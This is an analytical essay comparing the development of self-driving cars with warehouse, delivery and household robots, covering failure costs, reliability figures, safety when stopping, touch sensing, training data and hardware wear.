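Better machine learning has removed much of the work of getting a car to drive competently in an unfamiliar place. Tesla's supervised software already drives on most kinds of American road, and Wayve has shown something similar in several countries. Google's engineers needed about a year and a half to complete their ten routes, but a company starting today could reach that stage much sooner, as Dolgov's remark about demonstrations implies.

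Tesla's restrictions show how much work remains after that. Its driverless cars in Miami were confined to about 59 square miles in November, even after a large expansion. Customers who buy a Cybercab will be able to use it only inside Tesla's robotaxi areas, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026). Yet Tesla lets people use its software almost anywhere in the country if they supervise it. If competent driving were enough, Tesla would have little reason to keep its driverless cars in such small areas.

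Even with end-to-end learning, showing that a car is safe enough to run without a driver takes about as many miles as it did before. The test of 14 million miles without a serious crash applies however developers train the car. Tesla would need about 18 years to cover that distance at the pace of its first six driverless months, or six months at its October pace. A larger fleet would cover it much sooner, but a company has to decide to put that fleet on the road before it has the evidence.

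Simulation can shorten the process. By August 2024 Waymo had driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, compared with about 15 million on the road without a driver. Dolgov said that engineers can turn one real event into thousands of variations, but that simulated events have to occur about as often as they do in reality for the results to support a statistical claim about safety. Developers have very little real driving from which to estimate how often the rarest events occur. End-to-end training adds another difficulty, because each retrained network may behave differently in places where the previous version had a good record.

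Forecasters of robotics timelines should therefore discount the years Google spent on basic perception much more heavily than the years Waymo spent finding and fixing rare failures. The most optimistic precedent in the driving record is the two years after Tesla released version 12, which ended with a handful of cars in one city. Tesla also started with a large fleet of customers' cars to learn from, and no maker of household robots has a comparable fleet of robots.

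## Warehouse picking and the cost of a failure

A robotaxi needs to go millions of miles between serious failures before anyone should trust it without a driver. One of Amazon's newest warehouse robots dropped something on the floor about ten times an hour in early 2025, and the company used it anyway. Most of its failures cost very little. Low failure costs may let some robots reach paying customers much sooner than self-driving cars did.

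### How Vulcan fills a shelf

Amazon keeps goods in fabric bookcases called pods, which mobile robots carry to workers around the edge of the storage area. Workers stow new items in a pod's bins and later pick them out to fill orders. Amazon is developing robots for both jobs under the name Vulcan. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing robot, which does a job that people do by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

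The job is hard because the items vary widely. One warehouse can hold over a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time, so the robot often has only a rough estimate of an item's size and weight. Items go into pods fairly randomly, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*, so a book may end up beside a soft toy. Elastic bands across the front of each bin hold the items in but also obstruct the robot.

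A worker first checks each item, rejects unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One worker can feed three robots. Each robot has a rack of 32 items from which to find one that fits the pod in front of it. Cameras photograph the pod, and neural networks estimate how deep each bin is and where its contents are. The software then works out how much room the robot could make by pushing the contents aside. It chooses the item, bin and movement that should give the fastest overall rate, after allowing for the chance of failure.

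A separate machine hooks the elastic bands out of the way. The robot holds the item between two paddles with small conveyor belts on their inner faces. It slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin, pushes the contents aside, and runs the belts to feed the item into the gap. Force sensors measure how hard it is pushing and the actual width of the gap. If the item won't fit, the robot returns it to the rack. Older industrial robots often couldn't detect that they had hit something, and Amazon says they would either make an emergency stop or smash through.

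*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the picking robot, which has to take one particular item out of a cluttered bin. Its arm carries a camera and a suction cup. The camera finds the item and the best place to hold it, then checks that the cup has taken only that item. According to Amazon, Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the company's products and asks a worker to take over when it can't move something.

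In March 2025 the stowing robots averaged 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243. Inbound Logistics' *Enter* reports that the system had become three times as fast in 18 months. Amazon designed the robots to work more than 20 hours a day. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving the top shelves to robots would make the human stowers 4.5% faster, because they would no longer need stepladders.

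Amazon has still introduced Vulcan slowly. A trial in Spokane, Washington, grew from six robots to 30, according to *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported in November that Vulcan was working in only a couple of facilities and only on the top and bottom shelves. Manipulation took a long time to become useful even in buildings that Amazon controls. About ten years passed between the first of Amazon's public contests for picking robots, which ran from 2015 to 2017, and the 30-robot trial. Waymo took thirteen years to get from DARPA's 2007 race to its service in Chandler. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) points out that the 2015 contest was much easier than real warehouse work, because the organisers packed the bins lightly and set the objects side by side.

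### Is Vulcan 86% or 99% reliable?

Amazon had people check the results of 100,000 consecutive attempts at stowing:

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot stowed the item correctly | 85.86% |
| It kept hold of the item for another try | 9.31% |
| Something fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Another fault, such as an item sticking out of its bin | 0.82% |
| The robot damaged something | 0.24% |

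These figures look much worse than the usual estimate for warehouse robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, draws on interviews with roboticists to put reliability in such deployments above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. The gap may come mainly from different definitions of failure. Vulcan is 86% reliable if every attempt has to succeed, 95% if harmless retries don't count as failures, and 99.8% if only damage counts. The roboticists may also have had easier jobs in mind. Amazon's count is better evidence for Vulcan because it defines each result and covers so many attempts.

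The success rate also depends heavily on the state of the bin. When the robot could put an item straight into free space, it succeeded 91% of the time. When it first had to sweep the contents aside, it succeeded only 67% of the time, and nearly 10% of attempts ended with something on the floor, damaged or badly placed.

Boston Dynamics' Stretch has a simpler job. It finds cardboard boxes in a shipping container with its cameras, lifts them with suction and puts them on a conveyor. It handles only boxes, though their weights vary, and a small dent matters little. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch costs between $300,000 and $500,000, and they think it unloads faster than a person. A worker still has to bring it to each container. Stretch is fully commercialized, which makes it a better example of a mature product than Vulcan.

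### How many failures a business can afford

A robot is worth using if its failures cost less than it saves:

attempts per hour × chance of failure × cost per failure < hourly saving

Suppose a picking robot makes 600 attempts an hour and, before any failures, its work is worth $15 an hour more than the robot costs. The speed is realistic, since human pickers at Amazon take 5 to 10 seconds an item, or 360 to 720 items an hour. If each failure costs 50 cents because a worker has to pick something up, the robot breaks even at a 5% failure rate, or 30 failures an hour. If each failure costs $25 because the item breaks, it breaks even at 0.1%, or about one failure every 100 minutes.

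The saving depends on how busy the robot is. A $400,000 Stretch that lasts five years costs about $11 an hour if it works 20 hours a day, but $38 an hour if it works 40 hours a week. If it replaces one worker who costs $25 an hour, it saves $14 an hour at 20 hours a day and loses more than $13 an hour at 40 hours a week, before maintenance costs. A company with too little work for the robot would lose money even if the robot never failed.

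To stow 224 items an hour, Vulcan makes about 261 attempts, which lead to roughly ten falls, two other faults and 0.6 cases of damage. Amazon hasn't published what these cost. If a fall or other fault costs 50 cents and a damaged item costs $20, the total would be almost $19 an hour, more than the $15 saving in the example. Damage would account for about two thirds of that cost, though it makes up only 5% of the faults. Hudson and colleagues write that damage has to be very rare for the system to be commercially viable.

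More than a quarter of the damage happens when an item hits the floor, so preventing falls would also reduce damage. Another 10% comes from crushing light boxes, which a gentler grip should mostly fix. Books are harder to protect, because their pages can catch on a neighbouring item and fold back even when the two barely overlap.

A fairer calculation would count only the robot's extra failures, since people drop and break things too. But the result would still depend on money alone. A warehouse manager has no reason to reject a robot that drops twice as many toys as a person does if it saves more than the extra drops cost.

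Similar reasoning probably explains why Amazon could use an earlier robot, Robin, which moves packages with suction cups. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) reports that Amazon had deployed its method at multiple sites and that about 94% of picks in the test data succeeded. A 6% failure rate is acceptable when the robot can usually fix a failed pick by trying again.

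### Why breaking even is not enough for a car

If a robotaxi averages 15 mph and saves $15 an hour, it saves $1 a mile. If a crash with a serious injury or death costs the company $1 million, the company breaks even at one such crash per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have one about every 5 million miles, so the company could break even with cars five times as dangerous as human drivers. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drove 150 miles a day would have a serious crash about once a week, compared with about once a month for human drivers over the same distance.

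No regulator and few passengers would accept that. Regulators and passengers compare the car with a human driver, which is a stricter standard than breaking even unless a serious crash costs the company more than $5 million on average.

A company that understood this would assign a much higher cost to each crash. The collision that led to Cruise's suspension cost the company far more than an injury claim. If every serious crash carried a 1% chance of ending a $10 billion business, that risk alone would cost $100 million per crash, and the company would need to drive 100 million miles between crashes to break even. Waymo's record of three serious crashes in 271 million miles is close to that. The match is a coincidence, since the numbers are only illustrative, but the calculation shows why it might make sense for a robotaxi company to aim to be far safer than human drivers.

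### Delivery robots

Pavement delivery robots work in public places, as cars do, but their failures are usually about as minor as a warehouse robot's. Rivière and Denain report that wheeled ones travel at roughly 7 km/h and some four-legged ones reach 15 km/h. A two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 1,900 times the kinetic energy of a 50 kg robot at 7 km/h, so the robot is much less likely to injure someone badly.

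A meal-delivery robot can fail often and still be worth using. If it makes two deliveries an hour, saves $10 an hour, and costs its owner $20 for each failed delivery, it breaks even when a quarter of its deliveries fail. Customers would probably give up on the service before the failures bankrupted the company.

Moving around also tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Delivery robots still get stuck sometimes, occasionally in the middle of a road. The company may lose only a meal and a few minutes of a worker's time, but a cyclist who swerves around the robot could be badly hurt. The break-even rule doesn't count that harm unless the company has to pay for it.

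Food delivery robots were already operating commercially in Berkeley in 2019. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found them still confined to small zones in a handful of cities and classed them as pilot deployments. Companies seem to have been able to start early because failures had minor consequences, but that didn't make the service spread quickly.

### Long chores and corrected mistakes

One bad stow doesn't usually spoil the next one, so a warehouse can simply count Vulcan's failures. In a long chore, a single uncorrected failure can ruin everything. If a robot has to complete n steps, each step fails with probability f, and the robot corrects a share c of its failures, then

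chance of finishing = (1 − f × (1 − c))ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps and never corrects a mistake has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it corrects nine failures out of ten, its chance rises to about 90%, and if it corrects 99 out of 100, to 99%. Learning to correct mistakes can therefore help as much as raising the reliability of every step to 99.9% or 99.99%.

Vulcan still had the item safely in its grip after 66% of its failed attempts, which gives an idea of how often a robot catches its own failures. If a household robot succeeded at 99% of steps and corrected 66% of its failures, it would complete a 100-step chore 71% of the time. Corrections also take time. When Vulcan has to push things aside, an attempt that ends with the item back in the rack takes about 20 seconds, compared with 14 for a success.

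The formula assumes that steps fail independently, which is often wrong. A robot that picks up a knife by the blade has completed that step but made the next one much harder. Agia deals with this by choosing actions for the success of the whole sequence instead of one step at a time. He also developed methods for noticing failures while the robot is working, which it needs before it can correct them. One method checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, since erratic changes are a sign of trouble. Another uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is making progress.

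### A child may wash dishes but not drive

Sergey Levine's case for faster progress in robotics relies on robots being able to correct their mistakes. He told Patel that nobody would leave a teenager alone in a car to work out how to drive, even though a 16-year-old already knows a lot about the world. But most people would probably let a child try washing the dishes unsupervised. The child might break a plate, but more often they can correct a mistake, finish the job and learn how to avoid the mistake next time. Levine thinks robots can learn many tasks this way, but that a car's mistakes are usually too serious for it to do the same.

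Amazon's stowing robot is good evidence for him. Engineers let its software take extra risks on up to 5% of attempts, either by trying tighter gaps or by choosing a movement at random, and used the results to train a model that predicts which attempts will succeed. In a test on one robot, the model raised the stowing rate from about 308 items an hour to 326. No robotaxi company could let its cars choose one manoeuvre in twenty at random on a public road. However, Amazon's engineers must keep collecting new data as they change how the robot moves.

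Levine admits that some manipulation is "very safety-critical", and for those tasks he relies on the common sense of pretrained models. His comparison with a child doesn't extend to such tasks, since parents who let a seven-year-old wash plates would not let the child drain a pan of boiling pasta.

### Hot water, children and damage that shows up later

A robot that spills boiling water on someone's arm can't undo the burn. Suppose a household robot is worth $15 a day more than it costs, carries hot liquid five times a day, and costs its maker $250,000 whenever it burns someone badly. It breaks even at one serious burn per 83,000 trips with hot liquid. At that rate, 10,000 robots would cause about 220 serious burns a year. Families and regulators would surely demand a much better record, so for dangerous chores a robot faces the same kind of standard as a car.

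It would be easier to test, however. By the rule used for Waymo's crashes, showing that a robot spills less than once in 83,000 trips takes about 250,000 trips without a spill. A hundred robots that each carried a pan of cold water once a minute could finish that test in under two days with nobody nearby. Car companies can't collect millions of miles in real traffic as easily. But the test would cover only the kitchens and events that engineers thought to include, and they might not think of a toddler grabbing the robot's arm.

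Children make many of a household robot's ordinary mistakes more dangerous, such as leaving a knife near the edge of the counter. Amazon avoids most such problems by keeping people out of Vulcan's working area. A household could do something similar by running the robot while everyone is out, when its slowness would also matter less, but the robot could still start a fire or flood the kitchen.

Levine told Patel that a badly folded T-shirt is easy to spot, unlike a wrong answer from a chatbot. Many chores are like this, but even in a warehouse some faults go unnoticed at first. Vulcan sometimes fails to detect whether it has released an item thinner than 2 millimetres. An item that sticks out of a bin may cause no trouble until a mobile robot moves the pod.

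At home, a fridge door left slightly open does no harm if someone shuts it within a minute, but it could spoil all the food by morning. If the robot shrinks a jumper in the wash, the owner may not find out for a week, and the robot can learn from the mistake only if someone connects the shrunken jumper to the temperature the robot chose. Amazon paid people to check every one of those 100,000 attempts, and no family will do that. Cooking combines several of these problems, and Rivière and Denain note that its timing can make errors impossible to recover from.

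Levine's argument therefore works well for towels, toys and plastic cups, and much less well for a robot that runs a whole household. A maker could release a robot for the safe chores early and let it learn from them. But folding thousands of towels won't show whether the robot can safely carry soup past a child.

### Walking robots and the problem of stopping

A full-size walking robot can hurt someone even if it is only carrying towels. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from one. These robots balance by moving their stiff legs very quickly with powerful motors. If a robot falls anyway, its metal legs may still be moving fast and can hit anyone in the way.

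Many people have stood next to a half-size humanoid and felt safe, but Brooks warns that doubling every dimension makes a robot eight times as heavy, so the same movements involve eight times as much energy. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the larger robot's weight also drops from twice the height.

Few kitchens are large enough for a person to stay 3 metres away from a robot at the sink. Brooks expects that walking robots won't be certified to share space with people until someone invents a much safer design. In the comments under his essay, someone who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can keep such robots behind barriers, as they do with other robots. The commenter called two years a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial building. Brooks, who was once too close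 to a Digit when it fell, told readers not to expect this soon.

The usual way to handle danger around an industrial arm is to stop it, and this usually works. The base stays where it is, brakes hold the joints when the power goes off, and the arm stops adding energy to whatever has gone wrong. A Vulcan robot that stops for ten minutes misses about 37 stows. Even with an arm, stopping is not always enough, because an arm that has trapped someone's hand needs to release it, and one holding a pan of hot oil must not let go.

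A car also stays upright when it stops, but the traffic around it keeps moving. Another driver may hit it on a fast road, and it may block a fire engine on a narrow street. Its software has to decide whether stopping or moving is safer, and Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian when its software chose to pull over.

When a two-legged robot loses power, people nearby have very little time to get out of the way. The robot behaves like a pole balanced on its end, and the time in which a small lean grows almost threefold is roughly

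√(h ÷ g)

Here h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.9 metres, this comes to 0.3 seconds, and a one-degree lean grows to thirty degrees in a little over a second. The robot might be able to crouch or sit down first, but that requires working motors and sensors, and a fault in one of those may be why it has to stop.

A wheeled robot avoids much of this problem if its base is wide and heavy enough to keep it upright without power. Brooks predicts that makers will soon put wheels on their robots and keep calling them humanoids. Such a robot could stop much more safely beside a person, though most wheeled designs couldn't climb the stairs to put the towels away.

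## Household robots and the breadth of manipulation

Physical Intelligence, the company Sergey Levine co-founded, avoids the danger of a falling humanoid by putting two light arms on a wheeled base. Each arm has six joints and a two-fingered gripper. With this simple hardware, the company has attempted a wide range of housework, some of it in homes its robots had never entered.

### From π0 to π0.7

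The company builds vision-language-action models. Each one starts as a network trained on images and text, so it already encodes some information about objects such as teapots. It then learns from robot data to output movements.

Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations and released it in October 2024. It could fold laundry and clear a table. The company tested its next model, π0.5, only in homes that were not in the training data, first mock homes and then three real ones (*π0.5*, 2025). Rivière and Denain report that the training data came from around 104 homes, and that π0.5 did nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. π0.5 could put clothes in baskets and make beds, but it often needed more than one attempt.

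In November 2025 Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning, so its robots also improved through practice. A month later it took on a challenge from the roboticist Benjie Holson, who had listed 15 everyday tasks for a "Humanoid Olympics". Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company gave its latest model extra training on each task it tried, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The robots used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. They succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and completed 72% of the work counting partial progress. A version without the earlier robot training never succeeded and completed only 9% of the work.

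A hundred new tasks at nine hours each would need 900 hours of demonstrations, less than a tenth of what π0 used. A company can therefore add new skills quickly if it accepts robots that fail half the time, but making them reliable takes much more work, as it did with self-driving cars.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) presents a model that does many of these jobs without extra training for each one. Physical Intelligence trained it on successful and failed robot attempts, videos of people doing chores, and material from the web. People labelled robot attempts for quality and mistakes, so the model could learn from a bad attempt without copying it. During use, the robot's instructions always specify top quality and no mistakes.

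The company tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. Across all their experiments, Ai and colleagues report that success often exceeds 90% on familiar tasks. It falls to between 60% and 80% when the task is new or that particular robot has never done it. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether a task is new, because such a large dataset may contain a similar movement under another name.

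| Model | Training data | Test | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, April 2025 | About 104 homes, among other sources | Housework in new homes | Close to a version trained in the test homes | Slow, in videos often sped up |
| Late-2025 models | Demonstrations and practice | Folding clothes | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | A fifth of human speed on simple items, a tenth or less on jeans |
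| π0.6 with extra training, December 2025 | Usually under 9 extra hours per task | Humanoid Olympics tasks | 52% | About a fifth of human speed with a key |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Good and bad attempts, human video, web data | Familiar tasks, then new tasks or robots | Often over 90%, then 60% to 80% | More laundry and boxes per hour than the company's specialist models |

Six rooms are too few to show how the robot would do in most homes. A robot that failed in four homes out of ten would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in six in a row. Rivière and Denain also point out that a new building may be easier than familiar objects in a new state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it. Nobody had tested those variations when they wrote.

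Even 90% is a low success rate for daily housework. A robot that does ten chores a day, with a 90% chance of success at each, has a day without failures only about one day in three. To fail only once a month, it would have to succeed 99.7% of the time. That means cutting its failure rate thirtyfold, or adding about one and a half more nines of reliability. Robotaxis needed far more nines than that, although some of the household robot's failures could also be dangerous.

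Other reported success rates are much lower. The 88% failure rate in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) comes from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. This may not conflict with Physical Intelligence's results, because success rates depend heavily on how much work counts as one task. A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps and doesn't correct its mistakes would finish a 20-step chore only 12% of the time.

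### Dishwashers and paid laundry

Figure, an American company that makes a $130,000 humanoid, has concentrated on speed. According to Rivière and Denain, its robot can load and unload a dishwasher, add detergent and start the wash, and is only about 40% slower than a person. But it handles plates, bowls and glasses, not forks and knives, and Figure had not shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence's robots are slower but have done more in new places, and a household would want one robot that is both fast and able to work in a home it hasn't seen before.

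Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks in February 2026 and judged that none had reached even pilot deployment. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest, ahead of the other four, which included cooking and cleaning a kitchen.

However, robot arms had begun doing paid work in commercial laundries. DYNA Robotics reports that its system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. In an earlier 24-hour test, it folded about 850 napkins without human help. At that speed, folding 200,000 towels in three months would take two or three robots working day and night, so DYNA probably used several robots or a faster version.

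This is the best candidate so far for the single-task paid robot defined at the start. The 99% figure measures finished towels, though, so it doesn't show how often someone had to step in. Towels are also much more uniform than a family's clothes.

Weave, a start-up that uses Physical Intelligence's models, folds ordinary clothes with robots in a San Francisco laundromat and says it also does so in customers' homes. Its remote specialists intervene when a fold isn't presentable. Loki Robotics has run a cleaning robot in offices and on campuses for six months, but the robot needed teleoperation in many unusual situations. 1X sells its NEO robot with remote experts for chores the robot can't do. None of these companies has reported paid work with robot arms in homes without remote help.

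Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers do household work autonomously, and Rivière and Denain put their combined market at $10 billion. But their work is more like driving than general housekeeping, because they mainly have to follow a route over a surface and avoid obstacles.

### How housework differs from driving

Driving is one task with two main controls, steering and speed. A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers has 14 controls, not counting its base. If each control had ten settings, a car would have 100 combinations and the robot 100 trillion. A learned policy doesn't have to try them all, because most are useless, but the robot's policy can go wrong in far more ways than the car's.

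The objects are also harder to describe. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a wooden block, but a towel can crumple in so many ways that no short list of numbers describes its shape, which changes whenever the robot touches it.

A self-driving car should touch nothing but the road, so its software can treat almost any other predicted contact as a mistake. Housework requires contact, and a robot has to use the right amount of force. It has to press a sponge hard enough to remove grease and hold a tomato gently enough not to crush it, and the right force may be impossible to judge from how the object looks beforehand.

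Drivers in a city also share the same traffic rules, whereas neighbouring families may disagree about where the mugs go. A household robot therefore has to follow instructions that contradict what it learned in training. In one test of this ability, Ai and colleagues asked robots to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of the sorting shown throughout the training data. Earlier models struggled, and π0.7 did much better.

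Breadth might also be a problem because developers have to teach each skill separately. In his interview with Levine, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that a barista also restocks shelves, fixes the machine and moves between the counter and the till, and that each of those jobs might need thousands of demonstrations. Levine replied that a model with enough varied experience starts to combine skills by itself. One of his company's robots accidentally took two T-shirts from a bin and started folding one. When the other got in the way, the robot put it back, which nobody had planned to teach it to do.

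π0.7 offers more systematic evidence for Levine. It could press the plunger on a French press and scoop rice into a cooker, although the company had collected no robot data for either task. But when people simply asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a job of several stages and up to five minutes, it couldn't do it. A person had to guide it through the steps aloud. Its ability to combine skills therefore helps with short new tasks and is still weak on long ones.

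### Can cameras replace touch?

Figure and Tesla both plan to train humanoids by showing them videos of people at work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that videos and recorded motions leave out the most important information. A video shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or whether the object began to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025).

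Companies that expect dexterity to emerge from enough data often point to speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots, where learning from large datasets beat careful engineering. Brooks replies that engineers prepared that data using what they knew about human perception. Before a speech system learns from a recording, for example, software usually cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits it into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from telephone engineers' research into what a listener needs to hear. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording touch and compressing the important part of the signal, so Brooks thinks companies that collect more video are collecting the wrong data.

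The best reply comes from Holson, who works with Brooks at the robotics company Robust.AI. Brooks had quoted Holson's list of what training by demonstration lacked, including touch, force feedback at the wrist, fine finger control and precision better than 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson designed several of his Olympic tasks to be impossible without some of these. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within about three months, without force sensors. He had expected the hardest to take a year or more.

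The robot seems to judge force using cameras on its wrists. When the gripper closes, its rubber fingertips bend, and the object may bend too. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife flexes and the bread squashes. Holson thinks the network learns to judge force from these small changes in the image.

A rough calculation shows when this could work. π0.7 shrinks each image to 448 pixels across. If the camera sees an area 20 centimetres wide at the fingertips, one pixel covers about 0.45 mm. The force needed to shift something by one pixel is then

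force = stiffness × 0.45 mm

Suppose a soft fingertip needs 2 newtons, about the weight of a large apple, to bend by a millimetre. The camera could then detect forces down to about 0.9 newtons, which is probably good enough for spreading peanut butter. With a hard plastic finger that needs 50 newtons per millimetre, the camera would miss any force below about 22 newtons, which is enough to crush a strawberry. Networks can detect shifts smaller than a pixel, so these limits aren't exact. But a camera can't see a fingertip behind a plate or a key inside a pocket.

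A robot that relies on cameras also has little time to react. π0.7's robots mostly move at 50 steps a second and carry out 15 or 25 steps before they follow a new plan, so each plan lasts 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A glass that slips from the gripper falls 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. A human hand tightens within about a tenth of a second of feeling a slip. A touch sensor would help a robot do the same only if a faster controller acted on its readings without waiting for the next plan.

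Another of Ai and colleagues' experiments supports both sides. They had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had collected no laundry data on those arms. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, did the same task. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 80%. The network had learned to use the cameras and grippers about as well as a skilled operator who is new to the arms. But these people have folded shirts by hand all their lives, and with the robot's arms they failed about one time in five. The unfamiliar arms explain some of these failures, and the lack of touch may well explain some too.

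*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a robot policy trained around the physical contact the robot should make, rather than a description of the task in words. The paper reports better results than π0.5 in new scenes with new objects. This supports giving contact a larger role in training, but it doesn't show that robots need a sense of touch.

The strongest form of Brooks's claim is harder to defend now that robots have completed Holson's tasks. Robots with cameras and two-fingered grippers can do a surprising range of housework at least some of the time, but they have not matched human speed or reliability. Amazon gave Vulcan force sensors even though its job is narrower than running a kitchen. Touch may matter more for reaching very high reliability than for completing a task in a demonstration.

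### Why customers pay for cars that record

A car is useful from the day its owner buys it, because the owner can drive. Tesla could therefore sell cars that recorded human driving years before its software could replace the driver. Nobody will pay much for a household robot that can't do housework, so a robot company has to build the robots and pay people to operate them.

A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would produce a million hours of driving data daily, enough to match π0's 10,000 hours of demonstrations in under 15 minutes. The recordings also include the exact steering and braking that a self-driving car would need to copy.

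But robot companies can buy a lot of data. At $25 an hour, a million hours of teleoperation would cost $25 million in wages and take 500 people a year of full-time work. Several robot companies have raised far more than $25 million, although they would also need hundreds of robots and many different homes.

When Patel asked why Physical Intelligence didn't immediately hire a hundred times as many operators, Levine said more of the same data would mainly teach robots more tasks. Making them faster, more robust and better at unusual situations requires other kinds of data, and researchers don't yet fully know which. He estimated that robot datasets were 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on images and text, but said nobody knows how much data robots need.

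The variety of robot training data seems to matter more than the amount. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of their robot data that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short tasks it had not seen. A fleet of cars collects varied data at no extra cost, because its owners drive in storms and past accidents for their own reasons. A paid operator collecting robot data in a rented kitchen will see few unusual situations unless someone stages them.

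People doing their own housework could supply training data as human drivers do, if they wore cameras. But their hands don't match a robot's gripper, and video doesn't record force. Handheld grippers reduce the mismatch. *Contact-Anchored Policies* trained policies on data from people holding such a gripper, then used them on several robots. But people don't buy handheld grippers for their own housework, so someone still has to pay for the time spent collecting data.

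The history of self-driving cars also suggests that a customer fleet matters less than it seems to. Waymo never had one, and it opened a driverless service more than five years before Tesla did. Lacking a fleet is a real disadvantage for robot makers, but Waymo overcame the same disadvantage with patient funding and carefully chosen data.

### Does paid work start a cycle?

Levine proposes to make up for the missing fleet by starting with narrow jobs that customers will pay for. Once a robot does one job well enough to be deployed, developers can use its experience to train a better robot that can do more jobs. He calls this cycle a flywheel. Once it starts, revenue from the jobs helps pay for the data.

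Two partner companies reported some evidence of such a cycle in Physical Intelligence (2026). Weave compared two versions of π0.6, one with the laundromat's data in its early training and one without. The version trained with the data had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps and 50% fewer human interventions per load. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, found that training on its own data increased the number of items its robots packed per hour. One of its robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people helped for about 17 minutes in eight hours. At that rate, an operator who is busy half the time could look after about 14 such robots.

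These figures come from the companies themselves, all of which had a commercial interest in the results. Even so, the comparison between versions with and without the data isolates what the data added, and it shows that robots learned from paid work and then did that work better.

π0.7 gives a second reason for optimism. Physical Intelligence fed it recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures, and a version without those recordings did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Without labels for speed, quality and mistakes, poor data could make a model worse. With them, the model kept improving as the company added more, even though the average quality fell. A deployed robot's bad days can therefore be useful, provided that someone labels them.

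Customers may be able to supply some of that help by talking. After people had talked π0.7 through new kitchen tasks, the company used their instructions to train a second model that gave the robot its next step. The robot then did about as well without a person guiding it, and nobody had teleoperated it through those tasks. Owners could teach a robot this way far more easily than by recording joint movements, though the company's staff may have been better teachers than most owners would be.

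Levine's argument doesn't fully address a weakness in the cycle. Narrow jobs start sooner, but they produce repetitive data, which the experiment with the most varied 20% suggests helps least with new tasks. A robot that folds its millionth towel may learn little about loading a dishwasher. None of the partners' results shows that doing one paid job improves performance at another, so the evidence so far supports a cycle within each job more than one that leads to a general housekeeping robot.

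Improvement at a single job may also slow. Weave's interventions halved once, and a tenfold cut would take more than three halvings. Holson thinks each step towards working with different tables, lighting and socks needs about ten times as much data. If he is right, a fleet of laundry robots has to grow very quickly, as Waymo's mileage did, for progress to stay steady. Even so, he has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

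### Hands that wear out

Self-driving companies could buy a mass-produced car with a century of engineering behind it and spend their time on sensors and software, but robot companies also have to improve the body. DARPA could tell the teams of 2004 that an ordinary pickup truck could physically drive the whole course, while no one could tell robot companies that their hardware was capable of Holson's tasks. For example, Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

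Hands are the weakest part. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. The most common robot hand still has two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he benefits if customers doubt humanoids, but he has also sold thousands of robots to factories and knows how they wear out.

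Simple arithmetic favours simple hands. If each joint needs a repair after a certain average time,

repairs per year = number of joints ÷ average years between repairs

If each joint lasts five years, a robot with 14 joints (two six-joint arms and two one-joint grippers) needs about three repairs a year. Replacing the grippers with 20-joint hands raises the total to 52 joints and about ten repairs a year. Finger joints are small and take frequent knocks, so they would probably fail sooner than arm joints.

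A company therefore has to choose between a durable robot that can't do some chores and a more capable one that breaks more often. Physical Intelligence's results make the durable robot look like a better choice than it did in 2024, because two fingers and a camera were enough for so many tasks.

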